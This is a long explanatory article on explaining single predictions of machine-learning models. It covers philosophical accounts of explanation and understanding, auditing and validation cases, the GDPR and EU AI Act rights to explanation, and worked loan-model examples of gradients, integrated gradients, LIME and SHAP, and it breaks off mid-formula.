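# Explaining single predictions of machine-learning models: methods, philosophical accounts and limits

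## What does it mean to explain one prediction, and how does that differ from understanding the model?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one output for one input, such as why a bank's software refused an applicant or why a diagnostic program labelled a photograph of a mole as cancerous. Research on these explanations is part of explainable AI (XAI), also called interpretable machine learning. Philosophers work in the field alongside computer scientists because the research depends partly on what an explanation is and what a person must grasp to understand something. Explaining one output provides less than an understanding of the model that produced it, but how much less, and whether the difference matters to the person asking, is disputed.

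### How a model comes to make predictions

A bank has records of several thousand past borrowers, each pairing facts about the borrower (income, debts, missed payments, years in the current job) with an outcome (repaid or defaulted). In supervised learning, a training algorithm uses these records to produce a function f, which is the model. Given the facts x about a new applicant, the model returns a prediction f(x), here "will repay" or "will default". Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, write the two steps as a: Z → f and f: X → Y, where the algorithm a turns a dataset Z into the function f, and f turns features X into outcomes Y.

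Training is largely a matter of reducing error. A loss function L measures how far a prediction lies from the true outcome, and the average loss over n cases is the empirical risk:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The bank cares about the loss on people who are not in its records, so engineers hold some cases back and test the model on them. This procedure doesn't require anyone to be able to explain why f treats an applicant as it does.

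MYCIN, an early expert system that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, applied explicit rules of inference, and a physician could query it about the reasoning behind its advice (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*). In machine learning, by contrast, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to predict (Beisbart and Räz, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*), and any rules it follows come from the data.

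Many of the best predictors are deep neural networks, which pass an input through a long series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Anyone who has the model file can print all the weights, but the printout is of little use. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz apply the term both to the training of a network and to the path from a single input to its output.

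Interactions between inputs add to the difficulty caused by length. In a linear model, each input's contribution can be worked out without looking at the others. Páez stresses in *Axe the X in XAI* that in a nonlinear model the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the rest, so extra income may help one applicant a great deal and another not at all. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, since many different settings would predict equally well. This seems to confuse the settings that training could have produced with the one it did produce. The bank has that one on disk, and the difficulty is in making sense of the numbers.

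An explanation that a person can use has to leave things out. Watson and Floridi illustrate this with a thought experiment. Alice wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "cat". Her helper Bob correctly writes out the complete formula, about a hundred layers of a million parameters each. Alice could in principle do the arithmetic by hand and get "cat", but she would still have no idea why. Watson and Floridi compare Bob's answer to the map in Borges's story that is as large as the territory.

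### The output, the model and the world

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know one of three things. The refused applicant wants to know why f(x) was "will default". A regulator may want to know how the model treats applicants in general. An economist who trains a model on the same records may want to know why people default on loans, which is a question about the world.

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Páez recognises two possible explananda in machine learning, the single prediction and the whole model. Watson and Floridi likewise aim to explain the algorithm rather than the natural or social phenomenon it predicts. In practice, it is easy to confuse explaining the algorithm with explaining the phenomenon. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode. The postcode may correctly explain the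 refusal, but moving house would not improve her ability to repay.

Scientists in neuroscience, medicine, economics and other fields use explanations of models to draw conclusions about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation is perfectly faithful, meaning that it reports what the model actually relies on. Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its outcomes in the way the phenomenon produces them. The explanation therefore gives scientists at best a hypothesis, which needs outside evidence. Watson and Floridi are more hopeful, because they think a model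 that performs well has probably learned something valuable about its target. The two positions are compatible if scientists treat what the model seems to have learned as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

### Local, global and post hoc

A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Local and global explanations differ even when the model is small enough to read. Suppose the bank uses a decision tree with three tests. The first is whether the applicant missed more than one payment in the last two years. Of the applicants who did, the tree approves only those with an income above 40,000. Of the rest, it approves those whose debts are below half their income.

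Now take an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 28,000. The tree rejects her, and the local explanation is her path through it: she missed too many payments, and her income is too low to make up for them. This explanation is true and includes every step of the computation. But she cannot learn from it what would have happened if she had missed only one payment, because that depends on a test of her debts in a part of the tree her case never reached. The global explanation is the whole tree, which takes three sentences to describe.

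Researchers call models of this sort transparent, or inherently interpretable, because a person can read them directly. Transparency depends at least as much on a model's size as on its type. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who observes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

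When nobody can read a model, people usually explain it post hoc, by studying it after training, often with the help of a simpler model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a local post hoc method as a procedure that takes a function f and a point x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). The explanation may be a list of scores for the input features, a small tree, a region of the input space or another data point. Post hoc explanations can also be global. For example, an engineer may fit a small tree M, called a surrogate model, to imitate a network f everywhere, so that M(x) ≈ f(x).

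Many post hoc methods study only how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines a network's internal computations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its aim as finding the structures and regularities that cause the network's predictions. Some writers distinguish this work from post hoc explanation, though it also starts with a trained model.

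### Explanation and understanding

In the simplest case, an explanation answers a why-question. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying the methods of explainable AI, adds that people may ask for a contrast (why a refusal rather than an approval), a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a general pattern. Most philosophical accounts of scientific explanation require factivity, which means that everything an explanation states must be true, and so must the statement of what it explains. On this condition, the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston never explained combustion, however satisfying chemists found it. Whether understanding must also be factive is more controversial.

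A person can know why something happened without understanding why. Páez gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the earth is warming but cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. The philosopher James Woodward calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, or w-questions, and being able to answer a good range of them is a common test of *understanding-why*. In the lending case, Watson and Floridi ask what would have happened if the applicant had been wealthier or older. An applicant who can only repeat "it was my credit history" knows why the bank refused her, but she understands little about the decision because she cannot answer such questions.

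Philosophers disagree about how demanding the test should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Bradford Skow's example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, but has no idea how acid turns the paper red. In the example, this person does not understand why the paper turned red. Stephen Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People who chop onions understand why their eyes are watering, though few could describe the chemistry. An applicant who learns which facts tipped the decision, but not how the network combined them, is in much the same position as someone chopping onions.

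*Objectual understanding* means grasping a whole subject and how its parts fit together, as when someone understands the New York subway or the American Civil War. In machine learning, that subject is the model itself.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, draws another distinction, between understanding *that*, understanding *why* and understanding *with*. Understanding *that* the cat is on the mat is just being fully aware of it. Understanding *why* it is there means grasping a correct explanation, for example that the cat likes the mat. Understanding *with* applies to theories. A person understands a theory if they can use it to explain a range of phenomena, or at least follow such explanations. The theory need not be true. A historian can understand phlogiston theory very well, although the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion. Understanding a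 theory also comes in degrees, depending on how much of what it could explain a person can use it to explain.

Watson and Floridi borrow this idea from Strevens and say that interpretable machine learning should help people to understand with the model f, even where f is wrong about the world. Their wording is looser than his, because they count the ability to "predict or explain" with a model, while Strevens requires explanation. A loan officer who can predict the model's decisions but cannot explain any of them would meet Watson and Floridi's standard but not Strevens's.

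Strevens holds that both "understanding why" and "understanding with" require an explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist discussed above) argued that understanding is possible without one. For example, someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to put the explanation into words. Strevens answers that this person does grasp an explanation but cannot state it.

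Another of Lipton's cases is a fixed boxing match. The better boxer has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but a lucky punch knocks him out in the fifth. Lipton says that a spectator who knows only about the fix can understand why the other man won. Strevens disagrees because the spectator has the wrong explanation, and his argument seems stronger.

Páez nevertheless sides with Lipton on opaque models, and points to subway maps, which distort distances but still show travellers how the lines connect. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", which Páez complains loses any definite meaning if it covers whatever makes a model easier to understand. But it is also substantive. If Strevens is right, a device that supplies no correct explanation of a refusal can give the applicant only the impression of understanding why it happened, whereas on Páez's view it may help her actually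 understand.

Páez also doubts that anyone can understand a single decision in isolation. Answering w-questions about global warming requires some grasp of the atmosphere, and Páez reasons that answering them about a prediction likewise requires some grasp of the model. Understanding-why would then be objectual understanding on a local scale. In Páez's view, people who only vary the inputs and watch the outputs reach generalisations with a very weak inductive base. The example of the applicant and the decision tree partly supports Páez, since her path through the tree did not determine what the decision would have been with one fewer missed payment.

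But we can experiment on a trained model in a way we can't on the atmosphere. Watson and Floridi point out that anyone with access can run it on a new case with almost no effort. The applicant could ask the bank to enter one missed payment instead of two and learn whether the decision changes, without seeing the tree. The new decision would be as unexplained as the first, and knowing it hardly amounts to understanding, though it might be all she needs.

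Whether a person who receives good explanations of particular outputs also needs to understand the model may depend on their purpose. The answer may differ between an applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt before she reapplies to a bank and a regulator deciding whether the bank may keep using the model.

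## Who needs an explanation of a single decision, and for what?

Watson and Floridi name three aims for explaining a model: to audit it, to validate it and to make discoveries with it. They discuss the rights of people subject to automated decisions under auditing, but a refused applicant has a fourth aim, which is to learn whether to contest the decision or how she could get a different one.

### Auditing a model for discrimination

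The auditor may be a regulator, a court or the bank's own compliance staff, and needs to know whether the model discriminates on grounds such as race or sex. Watson and Floridi cite advertising software that showed ads for better-paid jobs to men more often than to women, and facial recognition programs that were trained mostly on white faces and were inaccurate for black and brown ones. These are facts about rates across many people, so nobody could have discovered them by explaining a single decision.

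A single decision can still provide evidence that a model uses a protected attribute. Suppose the auditor enters the refused applicant's details again with only her sex changed, and the model approves her. This shows that the output depends on sex in at least one case, which may be enough for a complaint. If the model refuses her again, the auditor learns much less, because sex may still matter for other applicants, or the model may rely on something correlated with sex, such as occupation.

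### Validation and the watermarked horses

Engineers validate a model to find out whether it will keep working on new data. A doctor may want the same assurance about a single diagnosis.

Watson and Floridi illustrate the problem with an image classifier for farm animals, taken from a 2016 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues. In their telling, the classifier labelled every training image correctly but mislabelled every horse in a later test. It had learned to recognise a small watermark that appeared on all the horse photographs in the training data and on none of the others.

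They compare this to the philosopher Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument that a belief can be both true and justified without being knowledge. If I read the time from a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago, my belief is true and I had good reason to trust the clock, but I am right only by luck. Similarly, someone might believe that a photograph shows a horse because a normally accurate classifier labelled it "horse". If the classifier was responding to the watermark, that person is also right only by luck.

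Many philosophers answer Gettier by requiring that a belief come from a reliable method, a view called reliabilism. Watson and Floridi think explanations help to meet this requirement because they let people check what a model relied on. But a method is reliable only for some range of cases. Looking for the watermark reliably finds horses in photographs from the source that added it, and fails only on photographs from elsewhere. The engineer therefore needs to know which feature the classifier uses to judge where it will stop working.

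In this version of the story, the test had already revealed that something was wrong, and the engineers needed an explanation only to find out what. The problem is harder to notice when the test images share the defect. Oh and Jin describe such a case from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. However, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, picked out the edges of the images and the laterality markers (labels showing which side of the body is which) as well as signs of disease. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the edges and markers happened to predict the diagnosis.

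DeGrave and colleagues checked the maps by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

One saliency map that highlighted a laterality marker would have justified an investigation, and a doctor with a single patient might reasonably have ignored the diagnosis because of it. A map that highlighted only the lungs would have given little assurance about the next image. A map also cannot show that a marker is irrelevant to the disease. Oh and Jin point out that the highlighting looks the same whether the feature is a clouded lung or a printed letter, and that people can tell which one matters only because they know what radiologists examine and where the images came from.

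### From the model to the world

Scientists may want an explanation to learn about what the model predicts. Watson and Floridi imagine a model that sorts patients with a poorly understood disease into groups whose illness develops very differently. The model has evidently found a signal that doctors have missed, and an explanation might reveal it. They add that this is not purely hypothetical, citing research from the early 2000s that connected gene activity with breast cancer outcomes. But by their own account, those researchers used clustering and survival analysis. The research shows that scientists can make discoveries from patterns in large datasets, but it offers little support for the claim that they can do so by explaining an opaque model.

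An explanation of one patient's classification might suggest a hypothesis, but a disease subtype is a claim about many patients, so scientists would need to compare explanations across the group. They would also face the objection from Oh and Jin that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together show how the world works. Let t be the true relation between inputs and outcomes in the world, f the model and g an explanation of the model. Scientists then rely on a chain (Oh and Jin use different letters):

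t ← f ← g

Reliability is how well f approximates t, and faithfulness is how well g describes f. Neither takes into account the structure of t, meaning the causes or mechanisms that produce the outcomes, which the scientists want to know about.

The X-ray networks are their easiest case, because testing at new hospitals exposed the problem. They then consider a feature that testing would not expose. Suppose that, in every population available for testing, radiographers tend to position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on the patient's position and a model that detects the disease will make identical predictions on all of this data. Adding another hospital would help only if position did not track disease there, which the example rules out.

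A single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would show which model relies on position. Since no such patient turns up by chance, researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Such a ward is hard to reconcile with the assumption that position predicts disease in every available population. Even so, researchers wouldn't look for the ward, or know how to edit the image, unless they already suspected that position was the problem.

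Their last case is a model that is correct on every possible input. Two such models could compute the same outputs by different internal steps, with only one model's steps matching the real mechanism. Each model also has a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who happens to have the matching model, and who takes its explanation as a description of the world, forms a true belief. But it is true by luck, like the belief of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, because she would have had exactly the same grounds for a false belief if she had been given the other model.

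Oh and Jin conclude that grounds which would be just as good if the belief were false cannot justify it when it is true. As a general rule this would be too strong, since all fallible evidence can accompany a false belief. A positive test is some evidence that a patient is ill, even though some healthy people test positive, because ill people test positive more often. But perfect predictions cannot help the scientist choose between the matching model and its imitator, because both are certain to produce them. They do rule out all the models that predict badly, which must raise the chance that her model works as the world does. How much it raises the chance depends on how many good predictors work that way, which she has to find out from other evidence.

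One reply is that engineers could build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model would describe something real. But the engineers supplied that part of the structure themselves, and the model can still carry out each step in a way that has no counterpart in nature.

According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that our understanding of the world is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about how a model relates to its target, rather than by the model's opacity. A programmer can use a function that calculates factorials without knowing how somebody coded it. Scientists who know only a little about how a network identifies melanoma can still use it to understand melanoma better, provided that independent evidence connects the model to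 the disease. The comparison is loose, because programmers know what a factorial is, while nobody specified in advance what the network should look for in a mole. But that difference seems to support her main point, since the missing evidence is about moles.

Sullivan holds that scientists don't need a detailed understanding of a model to learn about the world from it, while Oh and Jin hold that such an understanding would not be enough. Both accounts rely mainly on independent evidence, so they disagree less than it may appear. Oh and Jin also adopt Sullivan's distinction between showing how something could happen and showing how it actually does. They think explanations of models can help show how something could happen, although even then scientists need outside knowledge to separate serious hypotheses from accidents of the training data.

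### Contesting a decision or changing it

A refused loan applicant usually wants to contest the decision or change the result, rather than learn what causes default in general. Suppose the bank's records show that she missed two payments. If the entry is wrong, she should contest the decision, and she needs to know only that the model used it. If the entry is correct, she would do better to find out what would change the result, such as paying off a certain amount of debt. The most important factor in the refusal may not help her change the result. If that factor is her age, for example, she cannot change it, though she may be able to object to the bank's use of it.

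In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, similarly connects explanations to what people can do with them. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that people need to see errors if they have a right to correction, and the factors the decision-maker used if they have a right against discrimination.

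An explanation of a single decision can reveal an error in the applicant's data or identify a change that would help the applicant. BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers recognise that a company trained its system on biased data, failed to validate it properly or had no effective human oversight. These problems would not be apparent from how the model handled one application.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that people in the applicant's position want a justification, the reasons that support the decision, more than a scientific explanation of how it came about. The philosopher John Zerilli likewise restricts his account to the justification of decisions. But Beisbart and Räz add that giving the reasons for a decision requires some explanation of it. Otherwise the bank could defend its refusal by citing two missed payments, a respectable reason, when the model had in fact refused her because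 of her postcode.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

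Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble. Legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. The main ruling on the question is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

The dispute began when a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to an Austrian customer, known in the case as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested her credit was very good. It claimed trade secrecy protected the rest.

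The agency had only calculated a score, and it was the phone company that had refused. Before 2023, the agency might have used this as a defence, but that year the Court ruled in another case, SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract.

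An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the surrounding year, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer. Together these would have come close to explaining the whole model.

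The Court of Justice instead held that a person may demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. Bob's complete printout of the network for Alice would therefore fail the legal test as well as the philosophical one. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

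The judges say that people must be able to understand the *reasons* for a decision before they contest it, and in the next paragraph of the judgment they recognise a right to an explanation of how the *mechanism* functioned and of its result. But the formal ruling refers to *procedure* and principles, so these best describe what the law requires, while the need to understand reasons explains why the law requires it. The word "actually" is also important because it means the agency cannot offer a plausible account of equal weighting if it calculated the score in another way. The Court held that the agency must explain the discrepancy.

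The Court nevertheless suggested that an explanation could be very simple. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This answers one of Woodward's w-questions, and a company could produce it by rerunning the model, without describing any procedure. A person who learns that she would have passed with a different address knows something useful about the decision, but she does not know how the agency combined her address with everything else. The Court seems to have accepted this kind of local explanation because the purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions.

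CK does not automatically receive the information she would need to check what the agency tells her. If a company claims that this information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot ban all access to trade secrets.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds, and when

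Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions. The right covers decisions based on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for assessing creditworthiness, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*.

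The deployer, such as the bank that uses the system, must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The system's role concerns the whole organisation's procedure, including what its staff did with the output. The duty to explain the main elements is closest to a requirement to give reasons. The wording does not require an account of the model's internal mechanism, but some researchers claim that current methods cannot meet even this standard.

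Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It may cover a decision by a loan officer who considers a model's output alongside other information. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, which BEUC takes to mean that it does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

The starting date is not entirely clear, but on the face of the text the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A law firm's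 marked-up version of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the wording of Article 86 and no separate date for it.

Article 86 may not apply to any systems in practice yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could argue that Article 86 does not require it to explain a decision made today, or perhaps one made after 2027 if it keeps using the same model. Neither the postponement nor Article 111 mentions Article 86, so the courts may have to decide. Meanwhile, an applicant whose refusal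 was fully automated can rely on the GDPR, but an applicant refused by a loan officer who gave the model's output only modest weight may have no right to an explanation under either law.

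## How do the main methods explain a single prediction?

A bank that has to explain a refusal can choose among several well-known methods, and they may give different answers about the same applicant and the same model. The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

f = 2a + b + 3ab

where a is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if she can offer collateral (property the bank may take if she doesn't repay) and 0 otherwise. The bank grants the loan at a score of 4 or more. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have collateral, and having one does not make the other more likely. There are four equally common kinds of applicant:

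| Income (a) | Collateral (b) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | granted |

The average score is 2.25. The interaction term 3ab means that income raises the score more for an applicant who also has collateral, and it causes most of the differences below. The applicant who wants an explanation has neither income nor collateral, so her score is 0.

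### Gradients

The gradient of a model at an input is a list of numbers, one for each feature, giving the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers. They began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

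f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w is the gradient of f at x₀

One backward pass through the network is enough to compute w. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel and displayed the results as a saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would affect the score a lot. They expected bright pixels to lie on the object the network had recognised, and this happened often enough for the maps to help locate objects. In a 2013 competition their method had a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained the network on object locations.

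For the loan model, the rate of change is 2 + 3b for income and 1 + 3a for collateral, so the gradient at a = b = 0 is (2, 1). Income appears to matter twice as much as collateral. The gradient doesn't reflect the interaction here, because the interaction adds nothing to the output when one feature changes slightly and the other stays at 0.

But the applicant can't make a small change, since she either has collateral or doesn't. The gradient also depends on how the formula treats values between 0 and 1, which no applicant has. A bank that used 2a² + b + 3ab would give every applicant the same score as before, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Yet its gradient for this applicant would be (0, 1), so only collateral would appear to matter, even though both banks would make the same decisions.

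### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline r, which is supposed to represent the absence of any signal. For a photograph, r might be a completely black image. The method follows the straight line from r to x and adds up the gradients along the way:

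IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. The attributions (the numbers assigned to the features) should add up to f(x) − f(r), a property known as completeness. If they don't, engineers know they need more points.

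Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline among the features, so the attributions depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. In the loan model, that is someone with almost no income or collateral. The applicant herself fits this description, so she is compared with an identical baseline, and income and collateral both get attributions of 0.

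The bank could instead compare her with a successful applicant, so that r = (1, 1). Along the line from that applicant to her, income and collateral stay equal as they fall from 1 to 0. The gradient for income, 2 + 3b, averages 3.5, and the gradient for collateral averages 2.5. She has one unit less of each feature, so the attributions are −3.5 and −2.5. They add up to −6, which is her score minus the successful applicant's.

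A baseline can also be a whole population. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) writes integrated gradients as an average over a distribution of baselines. Averaging over all four kinds of applicant gives −1.375 for income and −0.875 for collateral. These numbers are no more correct than −3.5 and −2.5. They compare her with applicants in general, most of whom are refused, rather than with somebody who got the loan.

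The straight line is also a choice, because other paths from r to x produce attributions with the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few reasonable conditions, or axioms, rule out every method except those based on such paths, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers gave counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. It repairs the result with four different sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These theorems are useful to someone who already wants attributions that satisfy the axioms, but they don't determine which baseline the bank should use or whether the applicant wants an attribution at all.

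### LIME

Integrated gradients require access to a model's derivatives, whereas LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") requires only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

The software first makes many altered copies z of the input x, for example by deleting some words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the model on each copy and gives each result a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

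π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The number σ, known as the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls. The software then fits a simple model g to these results, choosing the g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a linear model with at most K features, and its coefficients are the explanation. To choose the K features, Ribeiro and colleagues used Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then fitted the chosen ones by least squares.

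The features in g can differ from those of the original model. A network may represent each word as a long list of numbers, while g records only whether the word is present. This makes the explanation readable but limits what it can express. For example, if the features in g are patches of an image, g cannot explain why a network labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia colour is in every patch.

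Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of the data like the watermark on the horses.

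The loan model has only four possible inputs, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. We leave out the limit on the number of features and suppose that each changed feature multiplies the weight by w. The applicant herself has weight 1, the two applicants who differ from her in one feature have weight w, and the successful applicant, who differs in both, has weight w². The formula for π gives these weights if D is straight-line distance and w = exp(−1/σ²).

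The linear part of the score, 2a + b, needs no approximation. Only 3ab does. Under these weights, a and b behave like two independent coin tosses, each of which comes up 1 with probability

p = w/(1 + w)

When a increases from 0 to 1, the product ab increases by b, which is p on average. The best linear fit therefore gives ab a slope of p in income and, by the same reasoning, a slope of p in collateral. Adding three times this to the linear part gives

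slope for income = 2 + 3p, slope for collateral = 1 + 3p

With a kernel width of σ = 0.5, the slopes for income and collateral are about 2.05 and 1.05, almost the same as the gradient. With σ = 1, they are about 2.81 and 1.81, and as σ grows, they approach 3.5 and 2.5. Income therefore appears to be anywhere from twice to 1.4 times as important as collateral, depending on the width the user chooses. A narrow kernel describes what happens when one thing changes, while a wide one weights all four kinds of applicant equally. Either choice is legitimate, but a bank's explanation is incomplete if it reports the slopes without the width.

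The fitted line also doesn't match the score it is supposed to explain. It gives the applicant −3p², which approaches −0.75 as the kernel becomes very wide, but her actual score is 0. Restoring the sparsity limit with K = 1 would remove collateral from the explanation, even though she can't get the loan without collateral.

### SHAP

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time and record how much each adds on arriving. The amount may depend on who is already there, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to single predictions under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The features are the members of the team, and feature i receives

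φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i, and n is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The function v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the values of the features in S.

For the loan applicant, four values are enough. If we know nothing about her, we expect the average score, 2.25. If we know only that her income is low, we expect 0.5, because half of such people have collateral and score 1. If we know only that she has no collateral, we expect 1. If we know both facts, the score is 0. There are two orders in which to learn them:

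| Order | Effect of income | Effect of collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Collateral first | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 |
| Average | −1.375 | −0.875 |

The two averages add up to −2.25, the difference between her score and the mean. They are negative, while the gradient and the LIME slopes are positive, because the slopes describe what more income would do for her and the SHAP values describe how much her low income held her below the average. The SHAP values match those from integrated gradients averaged over all applicants because the model is so simple, but the two methods can disagree sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, which limited it, while Shapley's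 method gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, only Shapley's formula satisfies three conditions. The attributions, plus a constant for the starting point, must add up to the output. A missing feature must receive an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate these conditions. In the loan example, the fitted line misses the applicant's score, so LIME's attributions and constant don't add up to it.

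They also show that a regression much like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses different weights. For a set of k known features out of n, the weight is

(n − 1)/[C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

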